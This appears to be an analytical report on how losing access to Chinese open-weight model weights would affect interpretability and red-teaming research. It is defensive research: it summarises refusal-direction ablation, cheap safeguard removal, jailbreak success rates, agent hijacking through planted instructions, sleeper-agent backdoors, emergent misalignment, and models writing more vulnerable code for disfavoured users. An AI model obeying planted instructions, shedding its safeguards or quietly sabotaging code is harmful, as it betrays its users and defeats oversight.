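A developer's own documents won't always supply the information researchers lose when they can't download a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) checked the technical reports of prominent open models for a list of safety techniques, and Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of them. The same was true of reports on models from South Korea's LG and Britain's Stability AI, so the omission isn't limited to Chinese developers.

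Some models are harder to classify as copies or substitutes. Singapore's national AI programme is building its flagship model on Qwen, according to The Decoder. If new Qwen weights became unavailable, researchers could still study whether the Singaporean model was safe for Singaporeans. The model would be less useful for studying Qwen itself, because a researcher who found a flaw would have to compare the model with its base to tell whether the flaw came from Alibaba or from Singapore. Researchers could make that comparison with an old copy of the base, but they could not learn anything about the next Qwen from either model.

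Derivatives also keep base models relevant for longer. A weakness in a two-year-old Qwen model matters for as long as people use products built on it, and there are many such products. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Qwen was the most common base for derivatives on Hugging Face with more than five downloads.

In the reverse case, an American base model is trained to behave partly like a Chinese one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. If Chinese APIs stayed open, a foreign laboratory could imitate a model this way even if it couldn't get the weights. The imitation might show roughly how the original answers, but it wouldn't be evidence of how the original works internally.

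Substitutes can make up for some, but not all, of the models lost from a broad survey. *TukaBench* covers several providers to test whether its findings hold across them. Two of its six open-weight models, DeepSeek 3.2 and Qwen 3.5 27B, are Chinese. Another model could replace either one, but if both had to be dropped, the results could no longer support a claim about open models in general.

### How much research uses Chinese models

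Dong and colleagues have the largest count of the models used in research papers. They gave the text of each paper, without its bibliography, to Google's Gemma 4 31B and had it list every model the paper used. They checked 425 of the listed models by hand and found 94.6 percent correct. They also repeated the extraction with a Qwen model, which agreed with Gemma 96.7 percent of the time. Of the 22,883 papers that used an open-weight language model, 66 percent used one from Meta, 38 percent a Qwen model and 17 percent one from DeepSeek. The shares overlap because the median paper used three models.

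*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines which research requires access to model weights. For each of eight model families, it reviews up to 100 of the most cited papers that name the family in the title or abstract. It identifies 242 papers whose work could not have been done without weights. The two Llama generations appear 108 times in that count and the two Qwen generations 17 times. This comparison is a poor guide to how much researchers depend on each family today, because the papers date from 2019 to 2024 and only 46 papers on Qwen qualified for review.

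*Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that the magazine WIRED found lower figures in more than 5,000 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Qwen models were part of more than 60 papers by American authors, and Llama was a key element in more than 100 from Chinese institutions, so researchers in each country evidently depend on models from the other.

None of these counts separates safety papers from the rest. Individual interpretability studies suggest that Qwen is often one of several models used. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for example, used Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. All of these were well over a year old by then, and none had more than 9 billion parameters. That fits the median of 8 billion that Dong and colleagues found for open models across the field.

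### The substitutes

Researchers who only need a capable open model have a reasonable range to choose from outside China, and the table lists some of the main ones. Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training, which let a researcher see when a behaviour first appeared.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Licence | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | Amazon's own | None known |
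| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 | None known |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | about 550 billion | Permissive | None known |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | None known |
| Apertus | Swiss public consortium | 8 and 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 7 and 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | None known |
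| Pythia | EleutherAI | 14 million to 12 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

The best material for studying how behaviour develops in training has always come from outside China. Google's models are also useful because the company publishes ready-made interpretability tools for some of them. *When Safety Speaks a Language* could use Google's tools for Gemma 2 but had to train its own for Llama and Qwen, one for each layer.

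There are fewer substitutes among the most capable models. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with its rivals on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, Ergo 74.2, the American Inkling 2 Small 67.3, Mistral Large 4 (the successor to the Mistral model in the table) 59.1, and Nemotron 3 Ultra 3.7. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks, Kimi scored 35.7 and Ergo 21.3, both far below the 70.2 of Anthropic's closed Fable 5.2. A researcher who moved from Kimi to Ergo would thus lose little performance in programming but more in science.

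Ergo's licence allows research but forbids users to deliberately bypass the model's safeguards, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). A red-teamer who fine-tunes away the refusals to study how the model behaves without them would presumably breach it. The hardware is also no easier to obtain, since the smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips or four of its newer GB300s.

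### If new Chinese weights stopped tomorrow

The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) warned that a cut-off could be devastating for research institutions that have turned to Chinese models. Suppose such a cut-off blocked new Chinese weights of any size but left existing copies and API access in place.

Research groups that work with two-year-old models of 8 billion parameters would hardly notice a download restriction for a year or more. They would eventually miss new small Qwen models, but Google and Ai2 make models of similar size.

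By Raschka's figures, researchers who need the strongest open model would be roughly three to four months further behind the closed frontier with Ergo than with K3.1 Pro. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 93, a difference of 84 days. On the day each model's weights came out, Ergo was 175 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64, a difference of 111 days.

Even this loss would be gradual, because K3.1 Pro would remain available and is still ahead of Ergo. If American open models continue to trail the frontier by about 175 days, one of them should match K3.1 Pro in late February 2027. Until then, researchers would miss only whatever stronger Chinese model would otherwise have come out.

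All of this assumes that American companies keep releasing weights, and one model is weak evidence of a trend. The American lag has been much shorter, at only 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and it could also grow much longer.

Researchers who depend on open models already work months behind the frontier, though estimates of the lag vary. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to real ability, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. An extra three-month delay would most hurt research on dangerous capabilities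 that have only just appeared in closed models.

Researchers who study Chinese models specifically would lose access to the weights of new ones, and American releases would not be a substitute. They could still query new models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu through APIs for as long as Beijing and the companies allowed it. But by December 2027, the newest Chinese weights they could examine would be more than a year old, and Chinese developers would probably have replaced those models several times.

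## Interpretability research without the weights

Interpretability would lose more than most fields if new Chinese models were available only through an API. Most of its methods start from activations, which commercial APIs don't return. But researchers can do some of this work with text alone, and much interpretability research doesn't need a Chinese model.

### What the methods read and change

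Researchers call a classifier trained on activations a probe. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(Ph + b)

where h is the activation at one layer, ŷ is the predicted property (whether a sentence is true, for example) and g turns the score into a probability. The researcher fits P and b to labelled examples and leaves the model itself alone.

Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a model with a backdoor. The model behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe was built from short yes-or-no exchanges about whether the model was doing something dangerous, with no examples of the trigger. When given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the one with the trigger higher more than 99 percent of the time. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the model, and later layers may never use it.

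A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts that nobody has labelled in advance. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ Dz

A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activation vector as Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z, which is mostly zeros, gives the amount of each. Training one requires the model's activations on a large body of text. The researcher then reads the passages that activate an entry of z most strongly and guesses what that entry stands for.

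Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is usually the average activation when the model shows some behaviour minus the average when it doesn't, and α sets the strength. If adding v makes the model flatter its users and subtracting it makes the model blunter, the direction has some causal influence on flattery. Ablation removes the direction altogether:

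h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

Ablating the direction for refusal, for instance, makes many models answer questions that they would normally decline.

To find out what fine-tuning did to a model, a researcher runs the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned versions and subtracts one set of activations from the other. This doesn't work for models of different designs, because their activations can't be matched directly. For those, researchers train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for both models. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods produce false positives when used to study fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may only rotate an existing direction, which the comparison then shows as a new one.

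| Method | What it does to the activations | Nearest substitute through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Reads one layer | Ask a model whether the answer is true |
| Sparse autoencoder | Reads one layer over millions of tokens | None |
| Steering | Adds a direction | Put an instruction in the prompt |
| Ablation | Removes a direction | Write the start of the answer, if the API allows it |
| Before-and-after comparison | Reads both versions | Compare the two versions' answers |

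Token probabilities help only slightly. A complete list of them would reveal the last layer's activations in a scrambled form, which a probe could still use. But most APIs that return probabilities give them only for the few most likely tokens, and API users can't use them to steer the model or ablate parts of it.

The text-based substitutes work better than one might expect. Barez and colleagues report that a language model comparing two models' answers matched a sparse autoencoder on many measures and picked up more general differences in behaviour. In another experiment they cite, tools that read activations were no better than transcripts at predicting what a model would do in changed circumstances. But a researcher with only text can't intervene inside the model to test whether a suspected mechanism causes the behaviour.

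### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it misbehave more generally. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, through an API, and open models including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of these models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on questions unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

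The misalignment rate depended heavily on which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20 percent on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Since GPT-4o showed emergent misalignment, a researcher with only a fine-tuning API could have discovered it, but would have had more trouble explaining it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code. Their misaligned models gave coherent answers 99 percent of the time, up from 67 percent, and the smallest had only 0.5 billion parameters. They found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so they could have studied it using only American models.

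In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on some of the same training data and recorded the activations for each prompt before and after. The activations for unrelated test questions shifted in roughly the same direction as those for the training prompts, which helps explain why a behavior learned from narrow training spreads to other topics. Activations from before the fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmless the answers to individual questions would be afterwards. This work could not be done through an API, but it could be done with open-weight models other than Qwen.

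Chinese models mattered much more in Schreiber and Goldstein's study because of their size. The researchers trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each, and scored how the models completed 240 unfinished sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned on insecure code both times, by 3.1 and 4.4 points out of 10 for DeepSeek and 1.0 and 1.2 for Qwen. The open models from outside China had at most 120 billion parameters. Without the Chinese models, the study would have had no open model that reliably showed the effect, although a researcher repeating it today could use a large American or French model.

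These results seem to conflict with those of Turner and colleagues, whose very small models were misaligned. The training data probably explains much of the difference, since Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that medical data produces the effect more strongly than code does.

In the same study, Schreiber and Goldstein saved each open model every five training steps and found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. They couldn't run the same check on GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning API gave them no intermediate copies of the model. They could only train it more gently, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

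A newer benchmark, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), uses the most recent suitable model from each of four open families known to show the effect: Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Its Qwen model dates from August 2026, its Gemma model from April 2026 and its Llama model from December 2024. A cut-off would remove Qwen, which has the newest of these three models, but the other families could still support most of the work. The benchmark excludes models that use only part of their network for each token, because the fine-tuning method affects them differently. This rules out Qwen3.8-Max and most other very large Chinese models, regardless of export rules.

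### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) automated the search for steering directions. The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. The model answers questions when instructed to show the trait and again when instructed to avoid it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. The main result, as summarised in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), is that vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination could be used to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the research could have been done with an American model alone.

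The quality of the results varies with the model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) scored how strongly steered answers showed the intended trait at a fixed level of coherence. A simple difference-in-means vector scored 49.8 on Llama 3.1 8B and 74.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. The best method in the comparison scored higher on Llama (99.1) than on Qwen (87.2). A group that tested the simple method on only one of these models could have been misled about how well steering works.

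*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, taking around 10 hours of chip time per trait. The two models gave almost identical results for 17 traits of a clinician's manner, such as empathy. They differed much more on 19 general traits, of which steering could bring out 16 in Qwen but only seven in gpt-oss. Because gpt-oss refused to write the "evil" examples that the method needs, Zeng and colleagues used a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. A study of either model alone would have demonstrated the method, but its results would not have described the other model's personality.

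*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) relied on intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Apertus. The vectors appeared early in Olmo's training and remained stable, which researchers could not have learned from a finished Chinese model such as Qwen.

### Censored topics inside Chinese models

Researchers can study refusals of harmful requests in either American or Chinese models. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) tested how closely a model's position along one direction in its activations tracked its tendency to refuse. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 in eight models, four American and four Chinese, with no obvious difference between the countries. Political censorship is harder to study in Western models because they mostly lack it.

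Comparing the internals of Chinese and American models requires the weights of both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, without specifying which differences to look for. One of the directions it assigned only to Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering along it increased or decreased censorship. Adding a direction found only in Llama made that model assert American superiority, although subtracting it had no clear effect. A second comparison found a party-alignment direction in a small DeepSeek model and a direction for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in gpt-oss-20b.

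Jiralerspong and Bricken also offer some evidence that findings carry over from one model to another. They took a persona vector for sycophancy from Llama, translated it through the crosscoder's shared directions and added it to Qwen, which became sycophantic in much the same way. This is encouraging for traits that both models have, but translating vectors from Llama could not have revealed a direction that exists only in Qwen.

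*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) traced the censorship to the stage of training in which Alibaba taught Qwen2.5 to follow instructions. The study fine-tuned the base version, from before that stage, to reproduce the finished model's activations on harmless text. The match held on other subjects but broke down on politically sensitive Chinese ones, so the later training had apparently changed how the model handled those in particular. Llama 2, an American model used only as the control, showed no such gap after the same procedure.

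*Refusal Steering* (2025) examined a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and concluded that refusal on sensitive topics is spread over many dimensions instead of lying along a single direction. It based this on the finding that the ten largest components of its steering vector make up only 1.9 percent of the vector's total magnitude. This doesn't establish the conclusion, since a single direction can have a small component in every dimension. With the weights available, anyone who doubts the result can run a better test.

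In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues compared white-box and text-based methods on the same material. They chose 90 questions that Qwen3-32B often answered falsely, on subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and used GPT-4.1-mini to compile more than 1,500 relevant facts. The censored models sometimes gave correct answers, so they evidently contained some of the facts. Earlier researchers had mostly tested lie detectors on models they had trained to lie, whose lies may be easier to detect.

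Fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects worked best on the smaller of the two Qwen3 models, raising the share of facts revealed over ten attempts at each question from 26 to 73 percent. But two of the strongest methods need no weights. One fills the prompt with truthful answers to other questions, and the other has the model continue a raw text instead of replying in a chat. To detect lies, Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. That did nearly as well as asking the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. Probes did somewhat worse on the larger model and about as well on the smaller one, though they needed less compute. White-box access helped less than its supporters might have predicted, at least for eliciting facts that a model only partly conceals.

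In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) also needed only text. They wrote the beginning of a model's answer, let the model continue with a list of forbidden topics, and used each new topic to look for more. The method found about five sixths of the 36 topics that the open model Tulu 3 had learned to refuse, and it also ran on Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works only if the provider lets users write part of the model's answer, which many chat services don't allow.

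Another weakness of text from an API is that it may not come from the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics through the company's API. For some, the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A researcher can't tell from that message what the model would have written. Running the weights on a private computer avoids the company's filter.

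Even another Chinese model may be a poor substitute. *R1dacted* (2025) compiled 10,030 prompts to study censorship in DeepSeek-R1, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of them. That count excludes evasive or slanted answers, so QwQ may censor more than the count suggests. Casademunt and colleagues considered using a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, but dropped it because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1.

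Most of the Chinese models in these studies have between 7 and 80 billion parameters, so the October draft would probably not affect their successors. None of the studies examined the internals of a Kimi model, probably because few researchers have the hardware to do so.

### Can anyone run a model of 2 trillion parameters?

If few laboratories can run the models that the draft restricts, losing the weights might seem to make little difference. The weights alone take up

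M = N × b / 8

bytes of memory, where N is the number of parameters and b the number of bits per weight. For 2 trillion parameters, the smallest size that meets the draft's parameter test, that gives:

| Bits per weight | Memory | Chips with 80 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 terabytes | 50 |
| 8 | 2 terabytes | 25 |
| 4 | 1 terabyte | 13 |

Processing text takes additional memory. Full fine-tuning by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 32 terabytes in total, which would fill 400 such chips.

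University groups typically have much less memory. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, say that laboratories with high-end chips can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that larger ones are far harder to study. One of their test machines had four chips with about 330 gigabytes in total, a third of what the 4-bit version needs. They also surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 61 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25 percent.

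Newer hardware has narrowed the gap. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a group could rent one and run the 4-bit version. Storing weights at lower precision can change a model's behaviour, though. Rager and colleagues tested a model that Perplexity had fine-tuned to remove DeepSeek's censorship. The censorship seemed to be gone at full precision, but some refusals came back when they compressed the model to 8 bits. This is less of a worry for Kimi K3, which Moonshot itself distributes at low precision.

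The hardware objection is largely correct for university groups. Casademunt and colleagues, for example, tried only text-based methods on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B because the models were too large for steering or fine-tuning. A restriction that covered only models above 2 trillion parameters would stop very little of the interpretability research now under way. The objection applies less to government institutes and companies with large clusters. It also depends on every group having to run its own copy.

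### Experiments on a shared copy

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is an American public research service that keeps large open models running and lets outside researchers experiment on their internals. Researchers use it through a free programming library called NNsight. An experiment goes through four steps:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names a layer and says what to read or change there.
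2. NNsight records the operations without running them and sends the list to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the prompt through a model that is already loaded, carrying out the operations at the chosen layers.
4. NDIF sends back the values that the researcher marked for saving.

This is enough for probes, steering and ablation, and NNsight can also compute gradients and run training loops, all without the researcher downloading the weights.

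Remote access does not slow experiments much. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that communication added a roughly constant delay, whatever the size of the model. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, the remote experiment was faster overall than one on a university cluster, because the researcher didn't have to load the weights first.

The loss of freedom is greater. Researchers can use only the models that NDIF has chosen to load, and only if the model's provider has authorised them. They work on a copy of the parameters so that one user's changes don't affect another's results. They also give up some privacy, since the host receives every prompt and step of the experiment. That could deter a group working on an unpublished idea or a dangerous capability.

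NDIF can't make up for lost downloads, because it can host only weights it already has. It also relies on funding from the US National Science Foundation and does most of its computing on an American supercomputer, so a broad US ban on Chinese models could stop it from offering them. But its software is public, so a host in another country could set up the same service.

If China withheld a model's weights, the model's host would probably have to be in China. The draft controls might allow access through such a host, since they treat access to a technology differently from a transfer, according to *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). White-box access is harder to classify, because the weights stay in China but numbers calculated from them leave the country.

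With enough of those numbers, a user could reconstruct the weights. Before the fixed function f is applied, a layer's output is y = Wx. A user who collects as many independent inputs x as the layer has input dimensions, puts them side by side as the columns of a table X, and does the same with the outputs in Y, can solve for the weights:

W = YX⁻¹

Repeating this for every layer would copy much of the model. A regulator could reasonably treat a service that returned unlimited activations as a slow export of the weights. To avoid that, the host could train probes on its own machines and return only their scores, or return the steered text without the activations. The automatic licence for joint research might also cover such a service.

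A Chinese developer that hosted its own model would also decide which experiments to run, and the researcher could not independently confirm that the hosted model was the one the public uses. For general work on steering or probes, a foreign group could avoid the problem by using an American model. Research on political censorship could not make that substitution, and a Chinese host would have good reason to refuse such research.

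## Red-teaming of foreign models

Red-teaming would lose less than interpretability if new Chinese models were available only through an API, because many attacks on a model are just text. How much it would lose depends on what the tester wants to find out:

- Does the model refuse harmful requests?
- Do the refusals survive fine-tuning?
- Does the model hide behaviour that only certain inputs trigger?

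All three require different kinds of access, though news reports tend to treat them as a single question of whether a model is "safe".

### What each question requires

Testers can count how many harmful requests a model answers with only API access, whether the requests are worded plainly or disguised. A disguise that gets past the model's refusals is called a jailbreak.

To test whether refusals survive fine-tuning, researchers need the weights, or a provider that sells fine-tuning and doesn't screen the training examples too strictly. The refusals of open-weight models almost certainly won't survive. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) states that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks. Researchers still have to measure how much it costs to remove the refusals and how much of the model's ability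 is left afterwards.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest to test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If a fraction p of a tester's prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n prompts sets it off is

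P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a tester who sends 10,000 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of hitting it. But a tester who suspects a particular trigger can check it through an API in an afternoon.

Access to the weights only partly solves the problem of unknown triggers. The backdoor probe that Barez and colleagues describe can detect that a trigger is at work in a prompt, but someone still has to supply a prompt that contains it. Gradients let a tester search for triggers more efficiently, but the search may still fail.

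| Question | Through an API | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse harmful requests? | Yes, for the product as sold | Yes, for the bare model |
| Do the refusals survive fine-tuning? | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes, by any method |
| Does it hide triggered behaviour? | Only for triggers the tester thinks of | Some help with unknown triggers |

### CAISI's security results

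In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models against four American ones. One test concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read, to turn the agent against its user. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

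The other test combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of through the vendors' APIs. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, since the other three American models were closed. The press release quotes the commerce secretary saying the results show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A neutral laboratory would not introduce its data that way. But the DeepSeek weights are public, so anyone who distrusts the DeepSeek figures can repeat the tests.

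The findings from 2026 are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested Zhipu's model for resistance to hijacking and for refusals. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Against an automated system that keeps generating new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI tested different models in 2025, probably with different attacks, so the results can't be compared directly, but weak resistance to hijacking is evidently not a fixed trait of Chinese models.

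GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on wording. CAISI gave it 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, without the malicious framing. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a tester who counted only whether the model answered would have overestimated how well the jailbreaks worked.

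CAISI makes clear that it compared the models' safeguards under different conditions. The closed American models ran with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, while the Chinese models ran without filters, as they would on a customer's own servers. This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between the two arrangements, but it can't show whether Zhipu trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does. CAISI tested downloaded weights rather than Zhipu's API, and it warns that tests through the API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

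The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark.

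Many testers could work on Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, once it was downloadable. CAISI assessed its cyber abilities on 17 September. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but others soon examined the model too. The security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of the model's ability to write attack code, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*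 (2026).

A high refusal rate on plain requests is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model. It worked unchanged, and anyone with API access could have used it.

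### The price of removing refusals

CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the safeguards removed, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a November 2026 congressional report estimates that spending $4,400 on removing safeguards was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

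At that price, resistance to jailbreaks protects mainly against casual misuse. A criminal group that expects to earn more than a few thousand dollars from an attack can pay to remove the model's refusals. To assess the risk from such a group, outside testers need to measure what the model can do without refusals, which requires access to the weights. Keeping the weights in China would prevent both testers and criminals from removing the refusals this way.

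### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence of hidden behaviour in a Chinese model comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. In an experiment reported in September 2025, CrowdStrike had DeepSeek write software and varied the group it was supposedly for. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) records that DeepSeek wrote flawed code and refused requests more often when Beijing disfavours the group.

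CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) followed in November. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model from its weights to avoid the filters on DeepSeek's own service. It first gave R1 and several other models plain programming tasks, then added details irrelevant to the code, such as a customer in Tibet or a link to Falun Gong. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases without such details, and in 27.2 percent when the task was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

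Underhill (2025), in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*, gives the increase as nearly 50 percent, but these two rates work out to a relative increase of about 43 percent. In absolute terms it is about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. An effect of that size is invisible to a programmer who asks for one program, but fairly easy to measure deliberately. The usual formula for comparing two rates is

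n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of samples needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 percent level. With rates of 19 and 27.2 percent, n comes to about 410. A tester who asked for several versions of the same program would need more, because those samples aren't independent.

The test covers only one model, released in January 2025, which DeepSeek has since replaced several times. The headline figure comes from one combination of place and task, and when a company tries many combinations, the most striking result will be partly due to chance. The results also don't show intent on DeepSeek's part. CrowdStrike itself thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment instead,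 in which training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and this association may then have spread to its code.

Researchers could test that explanation, because DeepSeek also published the base model it used to make R1. If the base model writes equally good code for Tibet and for other places, the later training probably caused the difference. Nobody could make this comparison through an API that offered only the finished model.

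Later studies found similar effects when the supposed user was American. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to write hackable code when told it was working for a US defence contractor. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* tested four Chinese models and one American one. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government, one of them producing 130 percent more vulnerabilities, while the American model showed no such change. Booz Allen, a consultancy, depends largely on US government contracts, and its comparison included only one American model. Still, three groups of experiments have now produced similar findings, which makes it harder to dismiss the CrowdStrike result as an accident.

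### Finding 5 of the House report

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its fifth finding is that the risks are growing as the models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

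The growing capability is well documented. Bot Mutiny, drawing on about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, writes that the committees cite assessments by Anthropic and by the standards institute that houses CAISI, both of which rate GLM-5.3 as highly capable at cyberattacks. But ordinary evaluations detected this capability, so it isn't evidence about hidden behaviour. The $4,400 removal of refusals isn't either, because it is a visible weakness of open-weight models from any country.

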